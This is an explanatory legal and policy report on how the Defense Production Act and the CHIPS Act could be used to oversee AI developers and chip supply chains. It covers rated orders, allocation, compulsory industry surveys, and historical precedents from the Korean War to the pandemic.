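# The Defense Production Act and the CHIPS Act as Tools of AI Policy

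## The two statutes and what they have to do with AI

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) and the CHIPS Act of 2022 are American laws for steering industry. Congress passed the DPA in the first months of the Korean War, when the Truman administration needed military supplies from civilian factories. Presidents still use it to put government orders ahead of a firm's other work, to question firms about their business and to pay for new production capacity. The CHIPS Act subsidises semiconductor factories and research in the United States. Both laws apply to AI developers and chipmakers as firms with products, suppliers and factories, although Congress wrote neither law to regulate artificial intelligence.

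Officials turn to these statutes largely because Congress has passed no general law on AI, and a federal agency needs statutory authority to make binding demands of a private company. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus in September and that the President opposed regulation. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November midterms was a fairly toothless measure on electricity costs. The Democrats then won both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard could follow. Passing one would take time, while officials can use their existing powers now.

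People who want to use the two laws for AI safety have three aims. The first is to learn what developers are training, how they protect it, and what their tests find. The Biden administration tried this in January 2024, when it began to require safety test results from AI companies (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The second is to pay for infrastructure that makes AI safer, such as data centres hardened against model theft or facilities where outsiders can test models. The third is to attach conditions to support, so that a company that takes public money also accepts duties that no statute imposes on all companies.

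### Models, computing power and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions.

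Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for every parameter for every token, a token being a fragment of a word:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in roughly 17 days. Policymakers like the operation count because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The count is only a rough guide to those abilities, since better methods achieve the same ability with less compute.

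The chips sit in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of them along with the networking, cooling and power supply they need. Developers use data centres both to train models and to run them for customers. The chips come through a long international supply chain. Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines from ASML of the Netherlands, and other firms supply the memory and package the parts together. The US government can easily impose legal orders on American developers and cloud companies, but much of the chip supply chain is abroad, where it has mostly had to offer money to bring production home.

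### The three titles of the Defense Production Act

The DPA descends from the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. Its original seven titles let the President requisition property, fix wages and prices, force the settlement of some labour disputes and control consumer credit, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a history and guide from the Congressional Research Service. Congress let the four titles with those powers lapse in 1953 and repealed them in 2009. The Act therefore no longer contains a general power to take over a company's property, which rules out some of the bolder ideas about nationalising AI under it.

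Title I covers priorities and allocations. The President can require a firm to accept an order that serves the national defense, called a rated order, and to fill it before its other work. Employment contracts are exempt, so the government cannot use rated orders to compel engineers to work. The same section lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities in such manner, upon such conditions" as he finds necessary, language that Levin (2025) quoted to a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Read literally, that could cover who gets cloud computing and on what terms. But Presidents have seldom used the allocation power since the Cold War, so there is little practice to show how broadly it applies.

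Title III lets the government fund production by lending money, guaranteeing private loans, buying or promising to buy output, subsidising materials, and installing its own equipment in private factories. Only "domestic sources" qualify, which means businesses in the United States and Canada and, in some circumstances, Britain and Australia. Before most of this spending, the President must issue a presidential determination, which is a formal finding that the product is essential to the national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that support is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it. Firms do not have to apply. The Pentagon is the main user of Title III, and Levin counts microelectronics among its recent investments.

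Title VII contains definitions, the sunset clause under which most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and various other powers. Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so long as the information is necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act. The Commerce Department uses this power to conduct compulsory surveys of industry. Section 708 allows voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate with the government's approval and gain a defence against antitrust claims. President Trump invoked section 708 in June 2026 for munitions. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reports that rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems were among the worst bottlenecks. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026)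 quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, as saying that the agreements let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude". AI developers that wanted to agree on common precautions could face the same antitrust concern, and section 708 could conceivably address it, though only for developers willing to take part.

### What counts as "national defense"

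Every major power in the Act depends on this phrase. The 1950 definition covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense". That was loose, but it pointed at the defense establishment. The current text in the U.S. Code begins with "programs for military and energy production or construction" and runs on through "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". A second sentence brings in emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Congress got there in steps:

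| Year | Change to the definition |
| --- | --- |
| 1953 | Named construction, military assistance to foreign nations and stockpiling |
| 1970 | Added space |
| 1992 | Rewrote the Act's definitions as a whole |
| 1994 | Added emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the federal disaster-relief law |
| 2003 | Added protection and restoration of critical infrastructure |
| 2009 | Added homeland security, and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations |

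The 2003 change probably matters most for AI. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, which the statute takes to include economic security and public health. A programme to defend the power grid or hospital networks against AI-assisted hacking would easily count as protecting critical infrastructure, but it would be much harder to make the case for one that stops chatbots giving bad medical advice.

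Other definitions are also flexible. A "critical technology" is any technology that the President designates as essential to the national defense. "Materials" include products and the technical information that goes with using them, and "services" include any effort "needed for or incidental to" a national defense programme. None of these definitions mentions software or trained models. A government lawyer could use this text to argue that a model is a product or a service, though Congress was plainly thinking of factories.

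Under this wide definition, agencies have used the Act to hire translators after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and to get ingredients for infant formula in 2022, according to *Reauthorization of the Defense Production Act*, a briefing from the Conference Board, a business research group. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the Act has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. Some lawmakers defend the flexibility, arguing that nobody can list future emergencies in advance. The definition may well widen again, since bills in the current Congress would add public health emergencies and housing.

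The breadth of the definition widens the purposes for which a President may act on AI, but it does not add to the actions available. Those are still the ones in the three titles, which are placing orders, allocating resources, paying companies, collecting information and approving agreements between competitors.

### Who holds the powers

The statute gives most of these powers to the President, who delegates them by executive order. The main order is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603* (2012), which is still in force. In *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), the law firm Covington calls it the government's "operating manual" for the Act.

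The order splits the Title I power among six cabinet secretaries by resource. Agriculture has food, Energy has all forms of energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transport, Defense has water, and Commerce has everything else. The order does not mention chips, servers, cloud computing or AI models, so they fall to Commerce, while the electricity for a data centre falls to Energy.

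An agency that holds this power can use it only after the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security determines in writing that a programme is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. If the Pentagon wants a batch of AI chips ahead of commercial buyers, for example, the Secretary of Defense makes the determination for the military programme. Commerce, which holds the power over chips, authorises the Pentagon to put a priority rating on its contracts, and the supplier then has to move those contracts to the front of the queue. For a civilian programme, such as protecting banks from AI-assisted attacks, the determination would normally come from Homeland Security.

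Title III authority is delegated more widely. Any agency that buys for the national defense can make the loans and purchases, and the order's list of such agencies includes NASA and the CIA. Only the President can make the determination that precedes most Title III spending. Officials who hold the other delegated powers also have the subpoena power, but they must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before using it.

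Presidents adjust these arrangements without Congress. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), which Trump signed in March, lets the Secretary of Energy use a Title I authority over domestic energy supplies that had belonged mainly to Commerce. Each department can now act independently of the other. The order does not mention AI, but electricity supply is one of the main constraints on new data centres, so even a technical change like this could affect them.

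### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act is a spending law and is much narrower than the Defense Production Act. It became law in August 2022 and provided about $39 billion for building and equipping semiconductor factories and about $11 billion for research, both under the Commerce Department, plus a tax credit for investment in chip plants. A company applies, Commerce negotiates an award with it, and the two sign an agreement covering what the company will build and the conditions it must meet. The statute sets some of these conditions, most importantly the guardrails, which limit a recipient's expansion and joint research in China and other countries of concern. Commerce set others in its funding notices and contracts. The government can take money back (a "clawback") if a recipient breaks certain conditions. The Act has no counterpart to the Defense Production Act's rated order, and it gives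 Commerce no authority over a company that never applies.

### Compelling a firm and paying it on terms

When the government compels a firm, the statute creates the duty, whether or not the firm consents. The government can impose duties on any company the statute covers, even one that wants nothing from the government, without offering a subsidy. But it may demand only what Congress authorised, and the firm can challenge in court a demand that it thinks goes further. When the government instead pays a firm on agreed terms, the duty comes from the agreement. The terms can include things that no statute compels, provided they stay within the purposes for which Congress supplied the money. However, they bind only the companies that sign, and the government's leverage depends on how much those companies want the money.

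A power that suits one of the three aims can therefore be nearly useless for another. The government needs compulsion to find out what every frontier developer is training, because the developer with the most to hide is the least likely to volunteer and a rich one may have no use for a grant. Section 705 is the most obvious source of that power. Compulsion does little to get a secure data centre built. A rated order might bring the chips and transformers sooner, but somebody still has to pay for them, and that requires Title III or a new appropriation.

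A chipmaker that takes a CHIPS award accepts conditions on its own factories, but those conditions do not bind the AI developers that later buy its chips. The federal government could try to make the chipmaker pass safety terms on to its customers. However, this would be far from the purpose of a factory subsidy, and a company with other sources of finance could turn the award down.

The government can also use compulsion for purposes that have little to do with safety. In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an ultimatum and threatened to use the DPA in a dispute over military use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Title I lets the government have its orders for a product filled first. It is much less clear whether it also lets the government demand a different product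 from the one the firm sells.

Section 705 lets Commerce require a developer to answer a survey, but gives it no authority to stop a model's release, even if the answers show that the developer's newest model failed a test for dangerous abilities.

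## Priority orders and allocation, from Korea to the pandemic

Presidents have used the priority and allocation powers in Title I of the DPA on metals, natural gas and medical supplies. Those cases are the best evidence of what a President could do with chips, cloud computing or AI models.

### The wartime controls and their end

Truman signed the Act in September 1950, and his administration soon used most of its seven titles. It froze prices and wages in January 1951, while the Federal Reserve tightened credit terms for cars and houses. Later that year the Commerce Department began rationing steel, copper and aluminium under the Controlled Materials Plan. Each quarter, officials estimated the supply of each metal and divided it among the agencies that sponsored military and essential civilian production. The agencies passed allotments to their main contractors, who passed portions to their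 subcontractors. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, cites the wartime rationing of metals as a use of Title I's broader powers, which he considers largely untested.

Support for the controls faded as inflation slowed and the war wound down. Eisenhower disliked them and started lifting wage and price controls within weeks of taking office in January 1953. According to Levin, Congress let the titles on prices, wages and labour disputes expire on 30 April, and those on requisition and credit on 30 June. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Nicastro (2024) traced the lapses to the 1953 amending act. That act also removed Title I's special provisions on meat and mostly ended the title's use in civilian markets, but kept the core powers over defense production.

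### The steel seizure

While the requisition title was still in force, a dispute over steel led to the best-known American ruling on what a President can do without a statute. In early 1952 the steelworkers' union wanted a raise. The companies refused to give one unless they could increase prices by more than the government's price controllers would accept. Truman feared that a strike would cut off weapons for the troops in Korea. On 8 April, hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. He relied on his general powers as President and commander in chief, not on any particular statute.

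In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Truman had no power to seize the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself, and that neither allowed the seizure. The DPA and one other statute let the President take property under certain conditions, but the government conceded that it had not met them and called the DPA's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. After the ruling, the government returned the mills to their owners, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

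Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a President's power was greatest when Congress had authorised his action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when he acted against Congress's will, as he thought Truman had. Disputes over the DPA's wording therefore matter, because a President who goes beyond the text cannot easily rely on his powers as commander in chief, even in wartime.

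A narrower seizure power still exists outside the DPA. The Selective Service Act lets the President take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order, but this applies mainly to goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces.

### Placing a rated order

The modern power to prioritize and allocate orders is in section 101 of the DPA, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*. The Commerce Department's detailed rules for using it are in the Code of Federal Regulations.

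Commerce has authorised four agencies to rate orders for approved national defense programmes: the Pentagon, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for much of the government. A private company can rate an order only if it has received a rated order itself or has explicit permission.

A valid order contains a rating, a specific delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the rules. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. The rating combines a priority level with a programme code, so a contract for a military radar set might be rated DO-A7, where A7 stands for defense electronics and communications equipment.

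DO is the ordinary priority rating, and DX is for programs of the highest urgency. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can approve a DX rating, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Pentagon gives DO ratings to about 300,000 contracts a year, so they are routine for traditional defense contractors.

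The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the buyer can cut this to as little as six hours. After accepting, the supplier has to rearrange its schedule only if it would otherwise miss the delivery date. A chip plant, for example, would delay commercial orders only if it could not otherwise deliver the Pentagon's order on time.

The supplier must also use the rating when it buys what it needs to fill the order. In the regulations' example, a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must put the same rating on its order for the semiconductors. The chip company does the same with its own suppliers, and so on down the chain. Small orders, generally those under $125,000, need no rating if the goods will arrive in time without one. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported that the Pentagon had found contractors who did not understand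 how to apply ratings throughout their supply chains.

A company with a rated order cannot automatically use the rating to expand its plant or buy production equipment, and has to apply for separate authority to do so. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) lists computers among the items that may need this authority, unless they are going into the product itself. An AI developer with a rated contract therefore could not automatically use it to get priority on servers for a new data centre.

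Ratings also have no legal force abroad. The Pentagon has arrangements with friendly governments under which it can ask their companies for priority. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) added Japan, South Korea and Singapore, among others, to the list of countries with these arrangements, which already included the Netherlands. The expanded list still did not include Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

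### When a firm may refuse

A firm must normally accept every rated order, and it cannot charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. If it cannot deliver by the date in the order, it must decline but offer the earliest date it can meet. It cannot decline a rated order just because commercial orders already fill its schedule.

Section 700.13 of the regulations also lets a supplier refuse in any of these cases, as long as it does not discriminate among customers:

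- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the firm does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The firm makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the DPA or related statutes.

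The exception for items a firm makes for its own use could protect a model that a developer has built but never offered to customers. However, each of these exceptions applies "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", and it is unclear how far Commerce could go in overriding them.

Baker thinks the statute can be read either way on whether the President can force a firm to take a new contract. Section 101 refers to "performance under contracts or orders", which could imply that a contract already exists. But it also lets the President require "acceptance and performance" by anyone he finds "capable", which sounds like a power to impose a new one. Commerce's regulations clearly require firms to accept new orders for things they already sell, so the serious doubt is about products they don't sell. Baker notes that government websites seem to take the broad view that the government can make firms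 accept those orders too. He argues that if Congress wants the government to have this power, it should say so clearly in the law. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in 2026 made the question urgent.

Pricing is also unclear. Baker reads the Act as not forcing a company to accept less than fair market value, but he calls the rules for setting that value in an emergency opaque. A frontier model has no obvious market price when it is provided on terms the developer has never offered.

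### Penalties and the liability shield

Willfully violating Title I is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both (50 U.S.C. § 4513). Congress set the fine in 1950 and has never raised it, so it is trivial for a large AI company. An injunction or the prospect of prison for an executive would matter more. A firm can ask Commerce for relief from exceptional hardship, but it must keep complying while it waits unless Commerce grants interim relief in writing. The firm can also go to federal district court.

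A company that puts a rated order first will often deliver other customers' orders late. Section 707 of the Act, titled *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* in the U.S. Code, protects the company from damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order". The protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service lists section 707 among the few provisions that do not expire with the rest of the Act.

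Courts have been fairly lenient toward firms that delivered late because they put government orders first. Eastern Air Lines won a judgment of about $24.5 million against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War. In 1976 a federal appeals court reversed the judgment, holding that informal government requests for priority could excuse a delay just as formal orders could.

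Section 707 may not cover tort claims, such as a lawsuit by somebody a product has harmed. Baker thinks it does not, because courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they set aside state law. Lawyers who defend manufacturers have argued the opposite, and the words "damages or penalties" do seem broad enough to include such claims. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under the DPA asked the government to reimburse them for what they had paid to settle veterans' claims. The Supreme Court held that section 707 provides immunity but not reimbursement. If a developer supplied a model under a rated order and the model then caused harm, section 707 might give the developer a defence, but it would not entitle the developer to reimbursement from the government.

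### Controlling a civilian market

Section 101(b) bars the President from using section 101 "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he makes two findings. He must find that the material is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense", and that the government could not otherwise meet its defense needs without "a significant dislocation" of the civilian market, enough to create "appreciable hardship". Some summaries give the impression that the President must find a product scarce before using any Title I power, but section 101(b) is narrower than that.

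A rated order for one batch of chips therefore needs no finding of scarcity. If it did, the Pentagon could hardly rate 300,000 contracts a year. Baker describes section 101(b) as a limit on allocation, and Commerce's regulations apply it that way. But its text covers all "the powers granted in this section", so a set of priority orders large enough to control a whole market would presumably need the findings too.

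The restriction also mentions only a "material". Congress added "services" to the allocation power in 1991 but did not add it to section 101(b). A government lawyer might therefore argue that the President could allocate cloud computing, a service, without finding it scarce. That would be an aggressive reading, and it would be odd for Congress to have protected markets for materials such as copper more carefully than markets for services.

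Commerce's regulations are much more cautious about allocation than the statute. They permit it only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the ordinary economy. Commerce has to spread the burden fairly among suppliers and cannot ration goods at the retail level. It can issue three types of order, none of which it appears to have tried on computing:

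| Order | What it does | How it might apply to computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set-aside | Makes a firm reserve capacity for rated orders it has yet to receive | A cloud company holds back some of its AI chips for government work |
| Directive | Makes a firm take, or refrain from, particular actions | A data centre switches from a commercial training run to a military project |
| Allotment | Sets the maximum quantity for a specific use | Commerce caps the chips available for a particular defense programme |

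A directive can require a firm to stop producing something or prohibit it from using a facility, so it is probably the closest thing in the DPA to a power to halt a training run. But the regulations tie its use to a shortage. An official who thought a model was dangerous would have to show that the chips were needed elsewhere for national defense, which might well be false even if the model were dangerous.

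The Act also controls scarce resources by banning hoarding. Once the President designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than the reasonable demands of business, personal or home consumption. The President could conceivably designate AI chips, but a developer building a very large data centre could easily show a business need for them.

### Gas for California, 2001

In the winter of 2000–2001, California's largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, was close to bankruptcy, and its natural gas suppliers threatened to stop deliveries because they doubted it could pay. The Clinton administration, in its last days, ordered the suppliers to keep selling. The Bush administration extended the orders for about two weeks, then let them lapse in early February. Gas continued to reach the utility's customers.

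Baker treats the orders as a use of section 101(c), a separate power over materials, equipment and services that help to maximise domestic energy supplies. To use this power, the President must find that they are scarce, critical and essential, and that the government cannot reasonably achieve its energy goal without it. Phil Gramm, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the DPA, objected that the orders had little to do with defense. The orders still show that a President can use the Act to make companies sell to a customer they would rather drop, at least briefly and for a product they already sell. Baker suggests that a future government might use the same power to route energy to server farms.

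### Ventilators, masks and vaccines

On 18 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Trump formally found that ventilators and protective equipment met the two conditions in section 101(b). This allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to control their distribution in the civilian market. Nine days later Trump told the Secretary to use the Act to get ventilators from General Motors, and in April the government gave the company a rated contract for 30,000. General Motors did not normally make medical devices, but it was already preparing to build ventilators with a specialist firm, Ventec, when Trump gave the order. The order is therefore little evidence of whether the government can make an unwilling company produce something new.

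Trump also directed officials to use the Act to obtain masks from 3M, which soon agreed to supply 166.5 million respirators, mostly from its factory in China. Officials told GAO that by September 2020 suppliers had delivered nearly all of the items ordered on rated contracts, which included 166.5 million respirators for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and roughly 181,000 ventilators for the health department. These figures do not show how many would have arrived without the ratings, and 3M already had a strong commercial reason to make masks.

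The case for priority ratings is clearer with vaccines, where several manufacturers were competing for the same supplies. *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed's mission*, published by the military's media service, DVIDS, reported that companies in the federal vaccine programme had received 18 priority ratings since August 2020, which helped them get materials and components first. The Biden administration also used priority contracts to help Merck make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. GAO counted 73 priority-related contracts and orders from March 2020 to September 2021, which supported vaccine manufacturing and gave priority to orders for more than 800 million N95 respirators.

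Priority orders do not create capacity by themselves, so other customers may have to wait. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics warned that its drug for thyroid eye disease would run short because its contract manufacturer had to give production slots to vaccines. If the Pentagon placed large rated orders for AI chips while factories were full, commercial developers, hospitals and universities would probably get their chips later.

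### The meatpacking order

In April 2020, outbreaks among workers closed several large slaughterhouses. Trump responded on 28 April with an order addressed to the Secretary of Agriculture, though many news reports described it as a command to keep the plants open. Trump found that meat and poultry met the conditions in section 101(b), delegated the Title I power to the Secretary and told him to "take all appropriate action" to keep processors operating in line with federal health guidance. The Secretary wrote to companies and state governors but did not issue a compulsory order to any plant.

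This mattered when workers' families sued Tyson Foods, one of the largest processors, over infections and deaths. Tyson tried to move the cases from state to federal court, which a company can do if it was acting under a federal officer's direction. It argued that the government had directed it to stay open. Two federal appeals courts rejected this argument, one in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), about events at an Iowa plant before Trump's order, and the other in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), about plants in Texas. The judges found that the government had encouraged Tyson and cooperated with it, but had not given it a command it had to obey.

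These rulings decided only which courts would hear the cases, not how far section 707 protects a company from liability. But a presidential statement that an AI developer's work is important may not amount to an order under the Act. Until an official with delegated power issues a specific order, the developer may have neither a duty to comply nor a strong claim to section 707's protection.

### How little anyone has tested allocation

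Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that the allocation power is worded so broadly that Presidents may be afraid to use it. He writes that the executive branch appears not to have used it since the Korean War, except to designate civilian aircraft for military use in a crisis. He thinks the Biden administration consulted companies and placed priority contracts during the pandemic, and so achieved much of what allocation could have done.

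In April 2020 FEMA issued an allocation order that barred the export of certain masks and gloves without its approval. Rozenshtein also counts the redirection of medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the pandemic as a use of the DPA's broader powers. Still, these were short-lived measures for physical goods in an obvious emergency, and they produced little law. Baker finds that most of the leading court cases on the substance of the DPA date from the 1950s.

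Several basic questions are therefore open, including whether an allocation order can override other federal laws, such as those on workplace safety. When Congress wants a power to apply "notwithstanding any other law", it usually says so expressly, and it did not do so here. Baker also expects companies to argue that a use of the Act for AI falls outside "national defense", or that it violates their rights to free speech, to freedom from unreasonable searches or to their property. They might also claim that the allocation power has lapsed through disuse, though American courts rarely accept this argument about a federal statute.

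Baker would have the government allocate computing power only in an emergency, such as a war or a sudden AI breakthrough by another country. He advises asking the Justice Department for a legal opinion beforehand and having Congress clarify the power before anyone needs it. That seems sensible, since otherwise the government might have to work out what "upon such conditions" means during a crisis. But an administration may prefer to leave the power vague. As Baker points out, the possibility that the government has the authority can be enough to get a company to cooperate, and if the company cooperates, a court has no chance to define the power.

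## Compulsory industry surveys, from the Cold War to the chip shortage

Section 705 of the DPA lets the government demand information rather than goods, and officials have used it far more regularly than the allocation power. The Commerce Department has used it to survey industries since the mid-1980s. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, now conducts the surveys. Their subjects have included rocket propulsion, bare circuit boards and underwater acoustic equipment. Before the recent boom, Commerce had last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

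### What the government may demand

Section 705 appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the President require reports from companies and individuals, make them keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony.

The demand must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforcing or administering the Act. That wording left some doubt about whether the power covered peacetime studies of whole industries. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of the people who own and work in them. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of the industrial base's capabilities "to support the national defense".

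In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) reads the purpose requirement strictly, arguing that a demand must have a concrete link to the Act's aim of ensuring the availability of goods and services critical to national defense. Mehra criticizes the Biden administration's order requiring reports from AI developers, but the argument would apply to any survey. The brief cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), a federal appeals court decision on a Clinton order about government contractors. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the court struck the order down for conflicting with federal labour law. Still, the 2003 sentence does tie industry studies to defense capabilities.

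The President must also issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after they define an inquiry's scope and purpose and confirm that no federal or "other responsible agency" already has adequate data. Under section 705, the power lasts for two years after the Act lapses, but the Act's sunset clause also covers section 705, so a court might have to reconcile the two provisions.

If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime. As under Title I, the maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which was $1,000 until 1992. Contempt is probably the more serious threat to a large company, since a judge can fine it daily until it complies. Witnesses may bring a lawyer and make their own record of their testimony. A company can usually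 keep its original documents on its premises if it supplies certified copies.

In return, officials may not publish or disclose answers that the President deems confidential or that the company asks them to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding them would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

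Confidentiality does not stop agencies from sharing survey answers with each other. In 1953 Congress barred disclosure of the Korean War price-control office's records to most other federal agencies, but it repealed that language in 1992, and the remaining text contains nothing similar. The Pentagon may therefore see what a company tells the Commerce Department.

### One survey, from request to report

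Commerce set out its survey procedures in a 2015 rule, part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS received only two public comments on the draft, one of them largely about insurance law, and made no substantive changes.

The 2024 survey of legacy chips shows how the procedure works. Legacy, or mature-node, chips are made with older manufacturing processes and used in cars, medical devices, telecommunications equipment and weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already surveyed the wider microelectronics industry at Congress's direction. On the first page of the questionnaire, *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, BIS told companies that the law required them to respond and that their individual answers would not affect their chances of receiving CHIPS Act money. After the report on that survey came out in December 2023, the Secretary of Commerce asked for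 another, on how American companies were buying legacy chips.

Requests more often come from the armed services, Homeland Security or NASA. Many agencies lack the staff to run a survey or the legal authority to make companies answer one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office. BIS drafts a questionnaire, tests it on outside experts and companies in the industry, and revises it. The budget office then reviews it under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits the paperwork agencies can impose on the public. BIS has a standing approval for this type of survey, which speeds up the review.

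A typical questionnaire covers employment, suppliers, production, finances, research and investment. BIS usually asks for three years of past data and an estimate for the year ahead, and it expects a company to spend 8 to 14 hours on the answers.

In January 2024 BIS sent the legacy chip questionnaire to a representative sample of American industry, and each recipient was legally required to reply. BIS can question companies several steps removed from the final product, as well as universities, charities and other government bodies (Federal Register, 2015). Recipients must answer completely and on time, and BIS treats a total as inadequate if it asked for the individual figures. A non-disclosure agreement with a customer does not exempt a recipient from answering, because the statutory duty overrides it.

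BIS may exempt a recipient that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection to the survey's subject, closed more than a year ago or has been in business for less than a year. It may also do so if answering would be impractical or take too much time. Extensions generally last two weeks at most, and the original deadline still applies while BIS considers a request. An AI start-up less than a year old could request an exemption, but BIS would not have to grant it.

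In December 2024, about eleven months after sending the questionnaires, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. The report found that the use of Chinese-made legacy chips was pervasive and that the companies using mature-node chips had limited knowledge of where they came from. Kharon, a company that sells supply-chain data, quotes Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, as calling companies "shockingly unaware" of their chips' sources. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) thought the main danger was Chinese subsidies, which could push prices down and drive other manufacturers out of business, rather than dependence on China. Later in December, the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Chinese policy on these chips, a step that can lead to tariffs.

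In its 2025 filing, BIS allows for up to 28,000 questionnaires a year across all its surveys, but bases its estimate of the government's costs on only four employees and no more than three surveys at a time. It assumes a 75 percent response rate when estimating the cost to companies. Since every recipient is legally required to answer or obtain an exemption, BIS apparently does not expect to pursue everyone who fails to reply.

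### Looking for Chinese equipment in telephone networks

In April 2011 Commerce sent a more intrusive survey to telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon. Fierce Network reported that dozens of carriers, software companies and IT companies received it. Commerce asked for a detailed account of the foreign-made hardware and software on their networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama invokes Cold-War law to unmask Chinese telecom spyware*. Officials were looking for signs of Chinese spying, so they also asked about security incidents, such as the discovery of "unauthorized electronic hardware".

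The questions even covered the makers of individual components, such as transceivers and the controllers for mobile base stations. Mischel Kwon, a former cybersecurity official, said the answers showed the authorities who had made which parts of the country's networks, according to a copy of the same news story in the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Obama Invokes Cold-War Security Powers to Unmask Chinese Telecom Spyware*.

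The public never saw that map. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security Assessment*, a one-page summary, describes what appears to be the resulting study. According to the summary, 89 network operators, including telephone and cable companies and data centre operators, reported on their security practices and use of outside contractors. Only authorised personnel at the Pentagon and other designated agencies could read the full report. BIS also marked its 2019 assessment of chip design and manufacturing as having no publicly available data.

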